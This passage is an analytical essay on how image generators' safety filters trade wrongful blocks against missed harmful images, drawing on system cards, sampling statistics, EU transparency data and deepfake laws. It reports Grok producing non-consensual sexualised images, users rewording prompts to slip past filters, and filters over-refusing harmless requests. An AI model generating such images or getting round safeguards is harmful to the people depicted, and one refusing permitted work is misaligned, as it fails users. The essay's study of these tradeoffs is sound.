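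The results for illegal instructions are less informative because the set from outside testers contained only 25 such examples, so each one accounts for 4 percentage points. Over-refusal for this category was 4.1 percent with or without the chat model.

With the chat model included, over-refusal was 0.7 percent on the prompts meant to reflect real use, about a twentieth of the rate on the outside testers' prompts. Both tests used the same system, so the choice of prompts alone explains the large difference in how cautious it appeared.

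Even the 0.7 percent figure comes from a prepared set of prompts rather than live use. OpenAI said it drew examples from across its safety categories to make the set representative of real use. Yet unsafe results were more common on this set than on prompts from people trying to break the safeguards. Either the set contained far more risky requests than ordinary use does, or the unsafe figure covers only the violating requests in it. The set also left out uploaded pictures, so it missed cases where the age classifier mistook adults in them for children.

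### What the 2026 system cards leave out

OpenAI's April 2026 card for Images 2.0 reports results only for prompts designed to produce violating images. It compares the standard mode with the thinking mode. A grading model judged every image ten times and decided by consensus whether it broke the policy.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating before filtering | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
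| Violating images that the filters caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Violating images that got through | 27 (0.9% of all images) | 58 (0.8% of all images) |

Both modes received the same 3,112 prompts. Thinking mode produced so few violating images that OpenAI ran the prompts again to get enough to measure the filters.

OpenAI attributes the gap between 22.0 and 6.7 percent to a training method called safe completions, which teaches the model to turn a violating request into a safe one. The filters then had fewer violating images to stop, but they caught a smaller share of them, perhaps because the model had already prevented many of the more obvious violations. After filtering, the two modes were almost equally safe.

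The card doesn't show how either mode treats harmless requests. In standard mode, 2,427 of the generated images did not break the policy, but OpenAI does not say how many of those its filters would have blocked. Its headline measure, "safe output", is the share of images that either follow the policy or are caught by the filters, so a system that blocked every image would score 100 percent. Standard mode scored 99.1 percent and thinking mode scored 99.2 percent.

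The figures for thinking mode do not include how often the model changes a request that was already harmless. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (2025), which introduced the method for GPT-5, reports that safe-completion training made the model both safer and more helpful than training it to refuse. That comparison concerned a chat model, which can answer the harmless part of a question about igniting fireworks and leave out the rest. An image generator has less room for compromise, since a user who asks for one wrestler pinning another can't use a picture of them shaking hands.

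The September 2026 card for Images 2.5 has the same gap. In OpenAI's tests of the main model, 77.0 percent of adversarial prompts resulted in a safe image, 21.9 percent in a block, and 1.09 percent in a violating image that reached the user. For Images 2.0, the shares on the same prompts were 75.2, 23.1 and 1.64 percent.

OpenAI labels the middle group "unsafe generation blocked" and marks higher values as better. But it defines the group to include any adversarial prompt that the safeguards blocked, even if the generator would have made a harmless picture from it. A stricter filter could move prompts from the first group to the middle one without making anyone safer, and the increase in blocks would count as an improvement on the card.

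The results for hateful images are the most encouraging. With the new system, blocks fell from 16.9 to 11.9 percent, safe images rose from 82.7 to 87.7 percent, and the share of violating images that reached users stayed at 0.36 percent. But the prompts were adversarial, written to get violating images, so these results don't show that someone who wants a picture for a history lesson would get fewer refusals.

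Some of the other changes involve very few images. The share of violating extremist images that reached users fell from 2.56 percent to zero, which would match a drop from one image to none in a set of 39 prompts. OpenAI notes that none of the changes in this measure was statistically significant.

Results from different cards also can't be compared. Images 2.0 let violating images through in 0.9 percent of cases in its own card's standard-mode test, but in 1.64 percent in the test for Images 2.5. OpenAI may have used harder prompts or a different setup the second time. The two cards also don't show whether over-refusal has gone up or down since March 2025.

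OpenAI launched Images 2.6 on November 4, 2026. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate card for it, covering safety evaluations, safeguards and the marking of images as AI-made. Readers can check the card for a refusal rate on harmless prompts and a description of how OpenAI chose those prompts.

OpenAI can measure over-refusal. It did so for images in 2025 and has done so for chat models since. The card for its new classifier of child abuse images has a section on precision in live use, but that classifier is only one of the filters that a request must pass.

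### Testing current generators

The systems in OVERT are now out of date. OpenAI alone has released several image models since. More recent safety tests don't necessarily measure the same thing. *A Safety Report*, published in 2026 by researchers at Fudan University and three other institutions, covers image generators as well as chat models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, but it focuses on resistance to attacks and compliance with regulations. GPT-5.2 had an average safe rate of 91.59 percent on standard safety tests for text, but that score doesn't measure how many harmless requests the model refuses.

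Individual complaints can suggest what a new test should include. In *API Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that the API for gpt-image-2 blocked prompts that always worked in ChatGPT, even with moderation set to low. OVERT found the opposite for DALL-E 3, with ChatGPT much stricter than the API. One user's experience can't establish a general difference, but it is a good reason to test both the API and ChatGPT again.

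The error message in that thread gave the stage of the block as output and the category as sexual content. With these details, a tester can record which check stopped a harmless prompt and look for the cause there.

Cheng and colleagues have made OVERT public, so anyone can run it on a current generator. But a low refusal rate would be hard to interpret, because companies may have used the published prompts to train or adjust their filters. A tester should add new pairs that no company has seen and keep some of them private for the next round.

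## Estimating wrongful blocks in live use and choosing a threshold

Measuring how many harmless requests a filter blocks in ordinary use requires a sample of real requests, which the provider has in its logs. By labeling a few thousand of them, the provider can estimate how often the filter blocks harmless requests and how often it allows harmful ones, and roughly how many more harmless requests a stricter threshold would block.

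### Sampling the blocked requests

To estimate wrongful blocks, the provider draws a random sample of the requests its filter blocked over a period such as a week. People then label each request as harmless or violating under the written policy. The provider should mix in some requests that the filter allowed, because labellers who know that every request was blocked may be too quick to label harmless ones as violating.

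Suppose the labellers find 120 harmless requests among 400 blocked ones, or 30 percent. The usual 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 400) ≈ 0.045

or 4.5 percentage points either way. If the filter blocks 2 percent of all traffic, wrongful blocks make up about 0.6 percent of all requests (30 percent of 2 percent), give or take 0.1 points. That is almost the same as the false positive rate when nearly all requests are harmless.

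The provider needs to know both the number of blocked requests and the share of them that are harmless. Suppose a filter blocks 2 percent of all requests, and 30 percent of those blocked are harmless. If a tightened filter blocks 4 percent and half of those are harmless, the harmless share has risen from 30 to 50 percent, but wrongful blocks have more than tripled, from 0.6 to 2 percent of all requests.

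A sample of 400 is enough for an overall figure but not for each kind of request. If only 20 of the 400 are medical, the margin of error for those is about 20 points, so a provider worried about medical images should sample them separately. The provider also needs separate samples of the chat model's refusals and of rewritten prompts, which don't appear in a log of filter blocks. It should count people as well as requests, because one person who submits the same prompt ten times creates ten entries.

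A provider can't simply send blocked images of suspected child abuse to its ordinary labelling team because, as Tech Policy Press points out, possessing such material is illegal in most cases.

### Sampling the requests that got through

Misses are harder to find because they are scattered among a huge number of harmless requests. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, explain that a random sample of removals is enough to estimate precision, while estimating recall requires searching what the system left up. If one in 1,000 allowed requests violates policy, a random sample of 1,000 will contain one violation on average and often none. It would take about 96,000 labels to estimate that rate to within a fifth of its true value, the goal Wei and colleagues set.

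The provider can avoid most of that work by sampling requests with high risk scores more heavily and then correcting for the uneven sampling. In this invented example, a filter with a threshold of 0.8 has blocked 20,000 of a million requests and allowed 980,000.

| Risk score | Allowed requests | Labelled | Found violating | Requests each label represents | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
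| 0.5 to 0.8 | 10,000 | 500 | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 70,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 70 | 700 |
| Below 0.2 | 900,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 600 | 0 |

If 70 percent of the blocks were correct, the filter caught about 14,000 violating requests and missed about 1,700, for a recall of 89 percent. This estimate is weakest in the bottom row, where finding no violations among 1,500 requests is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.2 percent. That rate would mean another 1,800 misses and a recall of 80 percent. The provider still has to sample low-scoring requests, because any kind of abuse that the classifier doesn't recognise will be among them.

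The table can also be used to estimate the effect of a stricter threshold before adopting it. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would catch about 1,000 more violating requests and block 9,000 more harmless ones, or 9 harmless requests for each additional violating one. Lowering it further to 0.2 would catch another 700 violating requests and block another 69,300 harmless ones, or 99 for each.

Wei and colleagues tried this kind of sampling on 1.7 million comments from news sites, using a simple keyword filter. The best version needed about half as many labels as random sampling. It put equal numbers of comments in each score band and used a small pilot sample to decide which bands needed more labels.

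*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate system that Pinterest has run every day for over a year. The system is more likely to select posts with more views and higher risk scores, so the estimate weights each selected post in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. A language model labels the posts about 15 times faster than people alone, at less than a tenth of the cost.

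When violations are rare, though, even small labelling errors can swamp the estimate. If 0.1 percent of views go to violating posts and the model wrongly marks 0.1 percent of harmless ones, about half of the violations it reports are false. Dobi and colleagues give a correction. If *m* is the measured share of violations, and *r* and *f* are the labeller's own recall and false positive rate, the true share is

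(*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

If the measured share is 0.19 percent, the recall (*r*) is 90 percent and the false positive rate (*f*) is 0.1 percent, then the true share is 0.1 percent. People have to label some of the same items to estimate *r* and *f*.

### Appeals, second attempts and departures

Successful appeals are easy to count, but they give only a minimum for the number of wrongful blocks. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by Meta staff, treats each one as the company's admission that a removal was wrong. In its hypothetical example, a company promises that no more than 3 percent of its removals will be wrong, then reverses 47,000 of a million, or 4.7 percent. These reversals show, without any sampling, that the company broke its promise, unless more than 36 percent of them were something other than real mistakes, such as gestures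 of goodwill.

However, a low count of successful appeals does not show that few blocks were wrong. Many people never appeal, and a company can reduce the count by granting fewer appeals without correcting any mistakes. The gap between successful appeals and wrongful blocks is probably wider for image generators than for social networks, since someone whose picture is blocked can just try again. If people won 60 appeals against the 20,000 blocks in the example above, those appeals would confirm that only 0.3 percent of the blocks were wrong, while the labelled sample put the figure at 30 percent. If successful appeals exceeded the upper limit of the sample's estimate, Agarwal and colleagues would look first for a fault in the records, such as an appeals log that covers a different period.

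When someone rewords a blocked prompt and gets a picture, the first block may have been wrongful, or the person may have found a way around a correct one, as The Verge did with Bing and the "two twin tall towers". Labellers need to read both prompts to tell which happened. A successful second attempt also makes a wrongful block much less harmful, because the user still gets a picture after losing a minute.

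When wrongly blocked users give up on a generator, its measured false positive rate falls because they send it no more prompts. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a study of the moderation tools that companies sell to other businesses, warns that systematic errors can lead the people affected to abandon a platform. A provider can estimate this loss by comparing users whose harmless requests scored just above the threshold, and were blocked, with users whose harmless requests scored just below it. The two groups should otherwise be much alike, so if fewer of the blocked users come back, the block is the likely reason.

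### What platforms report under European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish the "accuracy and rate of error" of their automated moderation (European Commission, *DSA brings transparency*). The first reports in a common format cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the figures for the eight largest social networks.

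These figures concern posts, not requests for images, but they show how little an error rate can mean without a description of the sample. If a platform's accuracy *a*, precision *p* and recall *r* all describe the same set of items, the share of violating items in that set must be

(1 − *a*) / [(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *p*)/*p*]

The last column applies this formula to the reported figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
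|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| YouTube, user posts | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |

It is implausible that 96 percent of TikTok posts break its rules. TikTok, X and Pinterest probably tested their systems on sets made up mostly of violating items, which raises precision, while Facebook and YouTube seem to have used something closer to ordinary posts. Snapchat's three figures can't all come from the same set, whatever its mix of violating and harmless posts. X's 99.8 percent precision is therefore not evidence that it removes fewer harmless posts than Facebook does.

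Accuracy is the least useful column. YouTube's accuracy was 98.9 percent even though its systems caught only about one violating post in 700, because most posts are harmless and leaving them alone counts as a correct decision. Wei and colleagues' keyword filter was nearly 95 percent accurate but found only a third of the toxic comments.

The law doesn't define accuracy. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, a company may calculate it from appeals, in which case granting fewer appeals would raise the reported figure. The law also doesn't require a company to set a target in advance, so there is often no benchmark to compare the result with.

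### When a tightening is worth its cost

Once a provider knows both error rates, it can apply the expected-cost rule and tighten the filter only while the harm prevented by catching more violations exceeds the harm from the added wrongful blocks. In a hypothetical month, a provider receives a million requests, of which 5,000 are violating and 995,000 are harmless.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
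| Recall | 90% | 96% | +6 points |
| False positive rate | 0.5% | 3% | +2.5 points |
| Violating requests caught | 4,500 | 4,800 | +300 |
| Violating requests missed | 500 | 200 | −300 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 4,975 | 29,850 | +24,875 |

The stricter threshold blocks 24,875 more harmless requests and catches 300 more violating ones, or about 83 additional wrongful blocks for each additional catch. It is worthwhile only if missing a violating request does, on average, more than about 83 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one.

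The decision between the two thresholds concerns only the 300 catches the new one adds and the wrongful blocks that come with them. Someone defending the new threshold might instead divide all 29,850 wrongful blocks by all 4,800 catches and report about 6 wrongful blocks per catch. That average is correct, but it includes the 4,500 catches the old threshold already made with about one wrongful block each.

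In general, with base rate *b*, a rise in recall of Δ*r* and a rise in the false positive rate of Δ*f*, the number of extra wrongful blocks for each extra catch is

(1 − *b*)Δ*f* / (*b*Δ*r*)

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, trace this rule to a 1954 paper on detecting electronic signals and recommend it for medical tests and for finding cracks in aircraft wings. They describe a breast cancer test that finds 80 of every 100 cancers at one threshold and 95 at a lower one, while false alarms rise from 20 to 50 per 100 healthy women. The false alarm rate therefore rises twice as much as the detection rate. If only one woman in 100 has cancer, there are 99 healthy women for each one who is ill, so the lower threshold adds 198 false alarms for each extra cancer it finds.

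The rule also works for a single request. The textbook chapter *Cost-Sensitive Learning* gives the threshold as the harm of a wrongful block divided by the combined harm of a wrongful block and a miss. If a miss is 83 times as bad as a wrongful block, a filter should block any request with more than a 1 in 84 chance of being violating, or about 1.2 percent. This works only if the score is a true probability, and many classifiers rank requests well without producing one. The labelled samples can be used to check the scores. If 10 percent of the requests that score between 0.5 and 0.8 are violating, as in the earlier table, those scores greatly overstate the risk.

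### Putting a price on each side

Most of the 24,875 extra wrongful blocks would probably do little harm. If 95 percent of them delayed the user by two minutes each, the total delay would be nearly 800 hours. The other 5 percent, about 1,240 blocks, matter much more. They might prevent a nurse from showing a patient how to examine her breasts, or cause an illustrator to miss a deadline.

Lost subscriptions are easier to price. If one wrongful block in 500 led someone to cancel a $20 monthly plan, the provider would lose about 50 subscribers, worth $12,000 a year. But that figure covers only the provider's loss. It leaves out the harm to the users who were blocked, such as a teacher on the free version who has no subscription to cancel.

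An average can also hide that some people are wrongly blocked far more often than others. If 2 percent of harmless requests are medical, and the filter blocks a quarter of those and about 2.5 percent of the rest, the overall false positive rate is still only about 3 percent. *Lost in Moderation* gives a similar example from text: misclassifying African-American English as hateful can silence the people who use it and lead them to take part less. A provider can account for this by setting a maximum false positive rate for each important kind of request, or by counting a person's tenth wrongful block as worse than the first.

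Failing to block an image, on the other hand, can harm the people depicted. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of about 50,000 conversations in which X users asked Grok for images, found that about 3 percent produced a non-consensual intimate picture. In 86 percent of those cases the target was one person, and about 23 percent of all targets were private individuals. Such a miss therefore usually injures an identifiable person who never chose to use the generator, and the injury grows if the picture spreads. A provider should count only the harm that its block prevents, which is less if the abuser can easily get the same picture elsewhere.

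Not every miss is that serious. Suppose that 30 of the 300 extra catches are fake nudes of real people and 270 are film posters with slightly too much blood. If the posters hardly matter, the stricter threshold adds about 830 wrongful blocks for each catch that matters. Tightening the threshold for sexual edits alone would probably catch the same 30 with far fewer wrongful blocks. Existing tools make this possible. For example, OpenAI's free moderation tool gives a separate score for each category.

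The weights assigned to different outcomes also have to be consistent with each other. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, a standard work on such decisions, warns against cost tables that make no economic sense. One easy mistake would be to double the weight of a fake nude by counting it both as a loss when the filter misses it and as a gain when the filter catches it.

Some people will object to assigning numerical weights to rights. Wei and colleagues describe the problem in terms of European law, where a wrongful removal interferes with freedom of expression and a miss can leave discrimination in place. They still treat the threshold as the way a company balances these harms, and they want precision and recall published separately so that others can judge that balance. That seems right even for a provider that refuses to assign weights, because the 83 to 1 figure comes from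 counting alone, and people can then argue about whether it is acceptable.

### Harms that some would never trade

Child abuse imagery is the hardest case for the rule. Runway, which makes image and video generators, calls its ban on sexual content involving children a "strict boundary" in *Our Approach to Child Safety* and threatens to ban violators permanently. OpenAI says its child safety team reports every instance of such material. On this view, it is a mistake even to ask how many wrongful blocks would justify letting through one sexual image of a child. Small inconveniences to many people don't add up to an injury of that kind, and the child never agreed to take the risk for them.

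Any threshold implies a rate of exchange between misses and wrongful blocks, even if nobody states it. Unless a filter blocks everything, it accepts some misses in exchange for fewer wrongful blocks. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, shows how to work backwards from a threshold to the values behind it. Herzog used 28 emergency doctors' decisions about injured patients to calculate how much more each doctor implicitly valued catching a serious case than avoiding a false alarm. The ratio ranged from 16 to 45 for the middle 90 percent of doctors. Patients with the same injury got very different treatment depending on who was on duty, and Herzog notes that decision makers are often unaware of their own ratio.

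The same analysis applies to OpenAI's 2025 age classifier, which missed few children but mistook many adults for children. A stricter setting would have missed fewer children but turned away more adults. By not choosing a stricter setting, OpenAI accepted some rate of tradeoff between missed children and adults turned away, but it has never published that rate.

The reply is correct as arithmetic, but it doesn't settle the moral question. A choice can imply a rate without making that rate acceptable, and it doesn't show that the people choosing would accept more abuse images if wrongful blocks became more annoying. People who hold the strict view can reasonably demand that the provider first set recall as high as it can while still offering the feature, and then look for ways to reduce wrongful blocks without lowering recall.

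One way to reduce errors is to use a better classifier. Some products combine a nudity detector with an age estimate, while others are trained on real abuse images, which the law makes hard to obtain. According to Tech Policy Press, products trained on abuse images can recognise abuse that the combined detectors miss, such as a picture in which the child's face is hidden or the nudity isn't explicit. The combined detectors also seem likelier to flag a picture of a toddler in the bath, since it shows both nudity and a child.

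Another option is to separate the block from its consequences. Swets and colleagues suggest setting several thresholds when the possible responses differ in severity. A provider could refuse to edit a picture on slight suspicion but require much stronger evidence before closing an account or contacting the police. A parent whose photo of a rash fails the check would then lose a drawing but keep years of email and family photos. Anyone arguing for a strict threshold has to consider the child who needs a doctor as well as the children the filter is meant to protect.

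### When a scandal brings imitators

People can learn from a publicised failure what a generator will produce and often how to prompt for it. If more of them then try, the base rate of harmful requests rises, and a threshold that was right the week before may now be too loose.

Grok is the clearest example. On December 31, 2025, Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made, and users quickly found that it would make similar pictures of other people, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Grok's output rose to nearly 600,000 images a day, according to The New York Times' *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*. Over nine days it posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, judged 65 percent of a sample of 20,000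 images to be sexualised. It estimated that about 23,000 sexualised images probably showed children.

Musk's post probably sped up an existing trend, since Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) dates the growth in such requests to late December. The post was also more like an advertisement than a news story about a failure. But people can learn the same lesson from a news story, as when coverage of Bing explained how to put SpongeBob in the cockpit.

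The evidence for a surge in volume is strong, but how much the base rate rose is much less certain. The 65 percent figure covers all sexualised images, whether or not the person shown consented. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* counted only non-consensual intimate images, and found that they made up about 3 percent and appeared throughout the period it studied. Neither figure compares the rate before and after the surge.

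Suppose a scandal makes the base rate in the worked example five times higher, while the two thresholds and the million requests stay the same.

| | Base rate 0.5% | Base rate 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Violating requests | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| Missed at the old threshold | 500 | 2,500 |
| Extra catches from tightening | 300 | 1,500 |
| Extra wrongful blocks | 24,875 | 24,375 |
| Extra wrongful blocks per extra catch | 83 | 16 |

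A provider willing to accept up to 50 wrongful blocks for each extra catch should have rejected this tightening before the scandal and should adopt it now, although neither its values nor the filter's accuracy has changed. The rule multiplies the base rate by the weight given to a miss, as Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) show, so a fivefold rise in either has about the same effect. Critics who see only that wrongful blocks rose sixfold, from 4,975 to more than 29,000, could easily mistake the tightening for overcorrection.

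The calculation assumes that the filter catches imitators as reliably as it catches everyone else, which may not be true. After X's January restrictions, The New York Times found that Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. If imitators change their wording like this, the stricter threshold will catch fewer than 1,500 of them, with more wrongful blocks for each one caught. If most of them copy one published prompt instead, a rule aimed at that prompt could stop them with far fewer wrongful blocks than a stricter threshold for everyone.

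Imitators also lose interest. Once the base rate falls back to 0.5 percent, each extra catch again comes with 83 wrongful blocks, and a provider with a limit of 50 should return to the old threshold. The provider can detect that fall only if it keeps sampling both allowed and blocked requests.

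## Why companies tighten too far, and what pushes them back

Once a scandal fades, a provider that counts its filter's mistakes should often return to its old threshold. It may still have reasons not to, because missed harmful images and wrongful blocks don't hurt it in the same proportion as they hurt everyone else.

When a filter misses an image it should have blocked, a reporter can publish the picture and name the company whose tool made it, and a victim's lawyer can attach it to a lawsuit. A wrongful block leaves only an error message on one person's screen. Thousands of others may have seen the same message that day, but only the company can count them, and most lost a minute or two and moved on.

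### How a company's costs differ from society's

Suppose that a miss does 100 times as much harm as a wrongful block. Under the expected-cost rule, society should accept up to 100 extra wrongful blocks for each extra catch. If the company bears only a share *m* of the harm from a miss and a share *w* of the harm from a wrongful block, its own limit is

100 × *m* / *w*

The shares below are invented.

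| | Share of a miss (*m*) | Share of a wrongful block (*w*) | Most extra blocks worth accepting per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 100% | 100% | 100 |
| Company before a scandal | 1% | 5% | 20 |
| Company during a scandal | 50% | 5% | 1,000 |

Self-interest can make the same filter too loose one month and too strict the next, even if the harm done by each mistake stays the same. Before the scandal, this company would reject a tightening that adds 83 wrongful blocks per catch, even though it would benefit society. During the scandal, it would adopt one that adds 400, which would leave society worse off.

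An image can hurt the company more than it hurts the public. Pictures of SpongeBob flying a plane at two towers probably hurt few people, but they embarrassed Microsoft around the world. A fake nude that circulates in one school can do a teenager lasting harm without hurting the company, because nobody outside the school hears of it.

### Where the pressure comes from

Journalists usually apply the first pressure. They also report wrongful blocks, but mostly funny ones, such as a refusal to draw a cat in a cowboy hat. They usually don't report it when a nurse can't get a diagram of a breast examination.

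Regulators and politicians often act on the same coverage. The UK government says it "called out" Grok's non-consensual images, "which led to the function being removed", although CBS News could still make such images later that January. A person shown in a fake nude has a much clearer legal claim than someone whose request a filter refused. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services that restrict objectionable material in good faith, and a provider's terms usually let it decide what its tool will generate.

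App stores can hurt a company faster than most courts can. In November 2018 Apple removed the app of Tumblr, a blogging site, after child abuse images got past Tumblr's filters. The next month Tumblr banned most adult content, and its classifier also flagged many harmless pictures. But a former engineer told Vox that Tumblr had been working on the ban for months, so Apple's decision may have affected only the timing. App stores now face pressure too. The European Commission is asking Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to curb tools for sexual deepfakes, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *EU ban on AI tools that make nonconsensual sexual deepfakes takes effect* (2026), a summary of a Courthouse News report.

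Business customers could push for stricter or looser filters. A bank with an image generator on its website wants no obscene pictures, while a medical publisher needs anatomical ones. The little evidence available doesn't suggest that business customers make filters stricter. In the OVERT test, DALL-E 3 refused far fewer harmless prompts through the API, which businesses use, than in ChatGPT. If OpenAI chose that difference, it was stricter in the product that showed its own name beside the picture.

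An employee who approves a looser filter risks blame if a harmful image gets through, but few colleagues will ask about the acceptable images that a strict filter blocks. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, gives a rare insider's account of this problem in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), where she writes that "broad restrictions always feel safest (and easiest!)". Staff often caught themselves asking whether people really needed better memes if someone could use the same memes to hurt others. Jang thought the question was flawed because it required staff to justify small everyday benefits against a hypothetical worst case. She doesn't describe OpenAI punishing anyone for letting a harmful image through, so the essay is better evidence of how staff think than of how managers reward them.

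### Three theories of lopsided caution

Legal scholars call one version of this problem collateral censorship. Jack Balkin, in *Free Speech and Hostile Environments* (1999), used the term for cases in which one party censors another's speech for fear that the government will hold the censoring party liable for it. *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity* (Felix Wu, 2011) explains that an intermediary, such as a bookshop or a website, gains much less from any one item than the speaker does but may face the same liability, so it will remove things that the speaker would have risked publishing. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Smith v. California* (1959) when it struck down a rule that made booksellers liable for obscene books even if they didn't know the contents, because sellers would then stock only books they had inspected.

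Part of this theory fits image generators well. One picture earns the company a few cents at most and could bring a lawsuit. But the theory assumes a legal threat, and several well-known tightenings had no obvious one. Microsoft was unlikely to be sued for allowing "four twenty", or Google for showing photos of gorillas when someone searched for "gorilla". The theory better explains Bing's ban on "Disney", which followed an intellectual property complaint, and Grok's tightening in 2026. A generator also makes the picture itself, so a court may treat the company as a creator rather than an intermediary, which would increase its legal risk.

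Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) offers an explanation that requires no legal threat. It starts from the finding that people judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall examples. As more people talk about a risk, others find it more plausible and talk about it too. Some join in because they trust what everyone else seems to believe, and others because they don't want to look callous. Activists, whom Kuran and Sunstein call availability entrepreneurs, may start the process on purpose. One of their examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built on a chemical dump, where they argue that public alarm far exceeded what the evidence of harm justified. They suggest insulating officials more from sudden public demands.

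This describes the Bing episode fairly well, since the images were memorable and the harm was small. It fits Grok less well, because Reuters, Bloomberg and others counted a great many images. Kuran and Sunstein accept that a cascade can do good by drawing attention to a real danger. A cascade can also make a company loosen its filters. In February 2024, people were widely sharing Gemini's pictures of Vikings and complaining that Google had been too careful. The theory therefore predicts that filters will tighten or loosen depending on the news, not that they will always end up too strict. Testing it would require comparing a filter's strictness with the amount of news coverage while holding the number of violating requests constant.

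A similar argument about medicines goes back further. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress required drug makers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) found that the number of new drugs fell from roughly 40 a year to about 16. Peltzman used a model to estimate how many would have appeared without the law, attributed the whole decline to the law, and concluded that consumers had lost more from the missing drugs than they had gained from avoiding ineffective ones.

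Peltzman mainly measured the losses. Others explained why a regulator might accept them. A harmful drug has identifiable victims, but when a drug never reaches the market, sick people don't know that it could have helped them. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the 1970s, complained that Congress had held countless hearings on drugs the agency approved and none on its failure to approve one.

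Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins (1975) disputed how Peltzman measured the benefits to consumers. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) found that drug research had also become much less productive in Britain, which had no such requirement in those years. The American decline was steeper, so the law probably caused part of it but not all. Daniel Carpenter (2002) found that the FDA approved drugs faster for diseases with well-funded patient groups or more news coverage, so the harm from delay was not always invisible, and organised patients could make the agency notice it.

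Jang borrows the phrase "invisible graveyards" from this debate to describe the good things that never happen because a company feared the worst case, though she finds it too morbid. The comparison is imperfect, because an American patient generally couldn't buy an unapproved drug, whereas someone whom Gemini refuses can try another generator within a minute. That person also knows about the refusal, and only the total number of refusals is hidden. Both differences should make image companies less overcautious than the FDA supposedly was. But Carpenter's finding seems to apply to image companies too. Instagram restored the breast cancer photographs after the Oversight Board had selected the case, and most people whose pictures are wrongly removed have no such ally.

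### What the law penalises

By early December 2026, several laws attached large penalties to fake intimate images or to the tools that make them.

| Law | Dates | What it prohibits or requires | Maximum penalty for a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Removal duty since May 19, 2026 | Platforms must remove reported intimate images within 48 hours | $53,088 per violation |
| Minnesota's nudification ban | In force August 1, 2026; paused October 2 | Companies may not let users make realistic nudes from photos of identifiable people | $500,000 per violation |
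| UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Became law April 29, 2026 | Bans making or supplying nudification tools; platforms must remove reported images within 48 hours | Criminal liability, including for executives |
| EU ban under the AI Act | Applies since December 2, 2026 | Bans systems that make such images or child abuse material and lack adequate safeguards | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

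None of these provisions penalises a company for refusing a harmless request.

The Take It Down Act even protects platforms from liability when they remove a lawful image by mistake, as long as they acted in good faith. Becca Branum, who directs the Free Expression Project at the Center for Democracy and Technology, has warned that the law encourages platforms to remove too much, according to Machine Herald's *FTC Begins Enforcing the TAKE IT DOWN Act One Year After Enactment* (2026), an AI-written summary of news coverage. The potential fines are large enough to make that plausible. Lawyers at Reed Smith point out that the Federal Trade Commission might count every view of an image as a separate violation. If it did, an image with 10,000 views after the deadline could cost a platform up to $531 million.

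The Act's effect on image generators is less direct. Its criminal ban on knowingly publishing such images took effect when the president signed it on May 19, 2025, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains that the removal duty covers services that provide a forum for users' content. That includes X, where Grok posted its pictures in public, but probably not a stand-alone generator that shows a picture only to the person who asked for it. The FTC (2026) has set up a website for complaints about platforms that miss the removal deadline, but the site has no equivalent for people whose lawful pictures a platform removes.

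Minnesota's ban targeted the nudification tools themselves. The state Senate passed it unanimously, and all but one member of the House supported it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). xAI sued in late July, arguing that the law violated its right to free speech. On September 4 a federal judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On October 2 an appeals court suspended the law while the case continues. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, so it doesn't show whether the judges found the law too broad.

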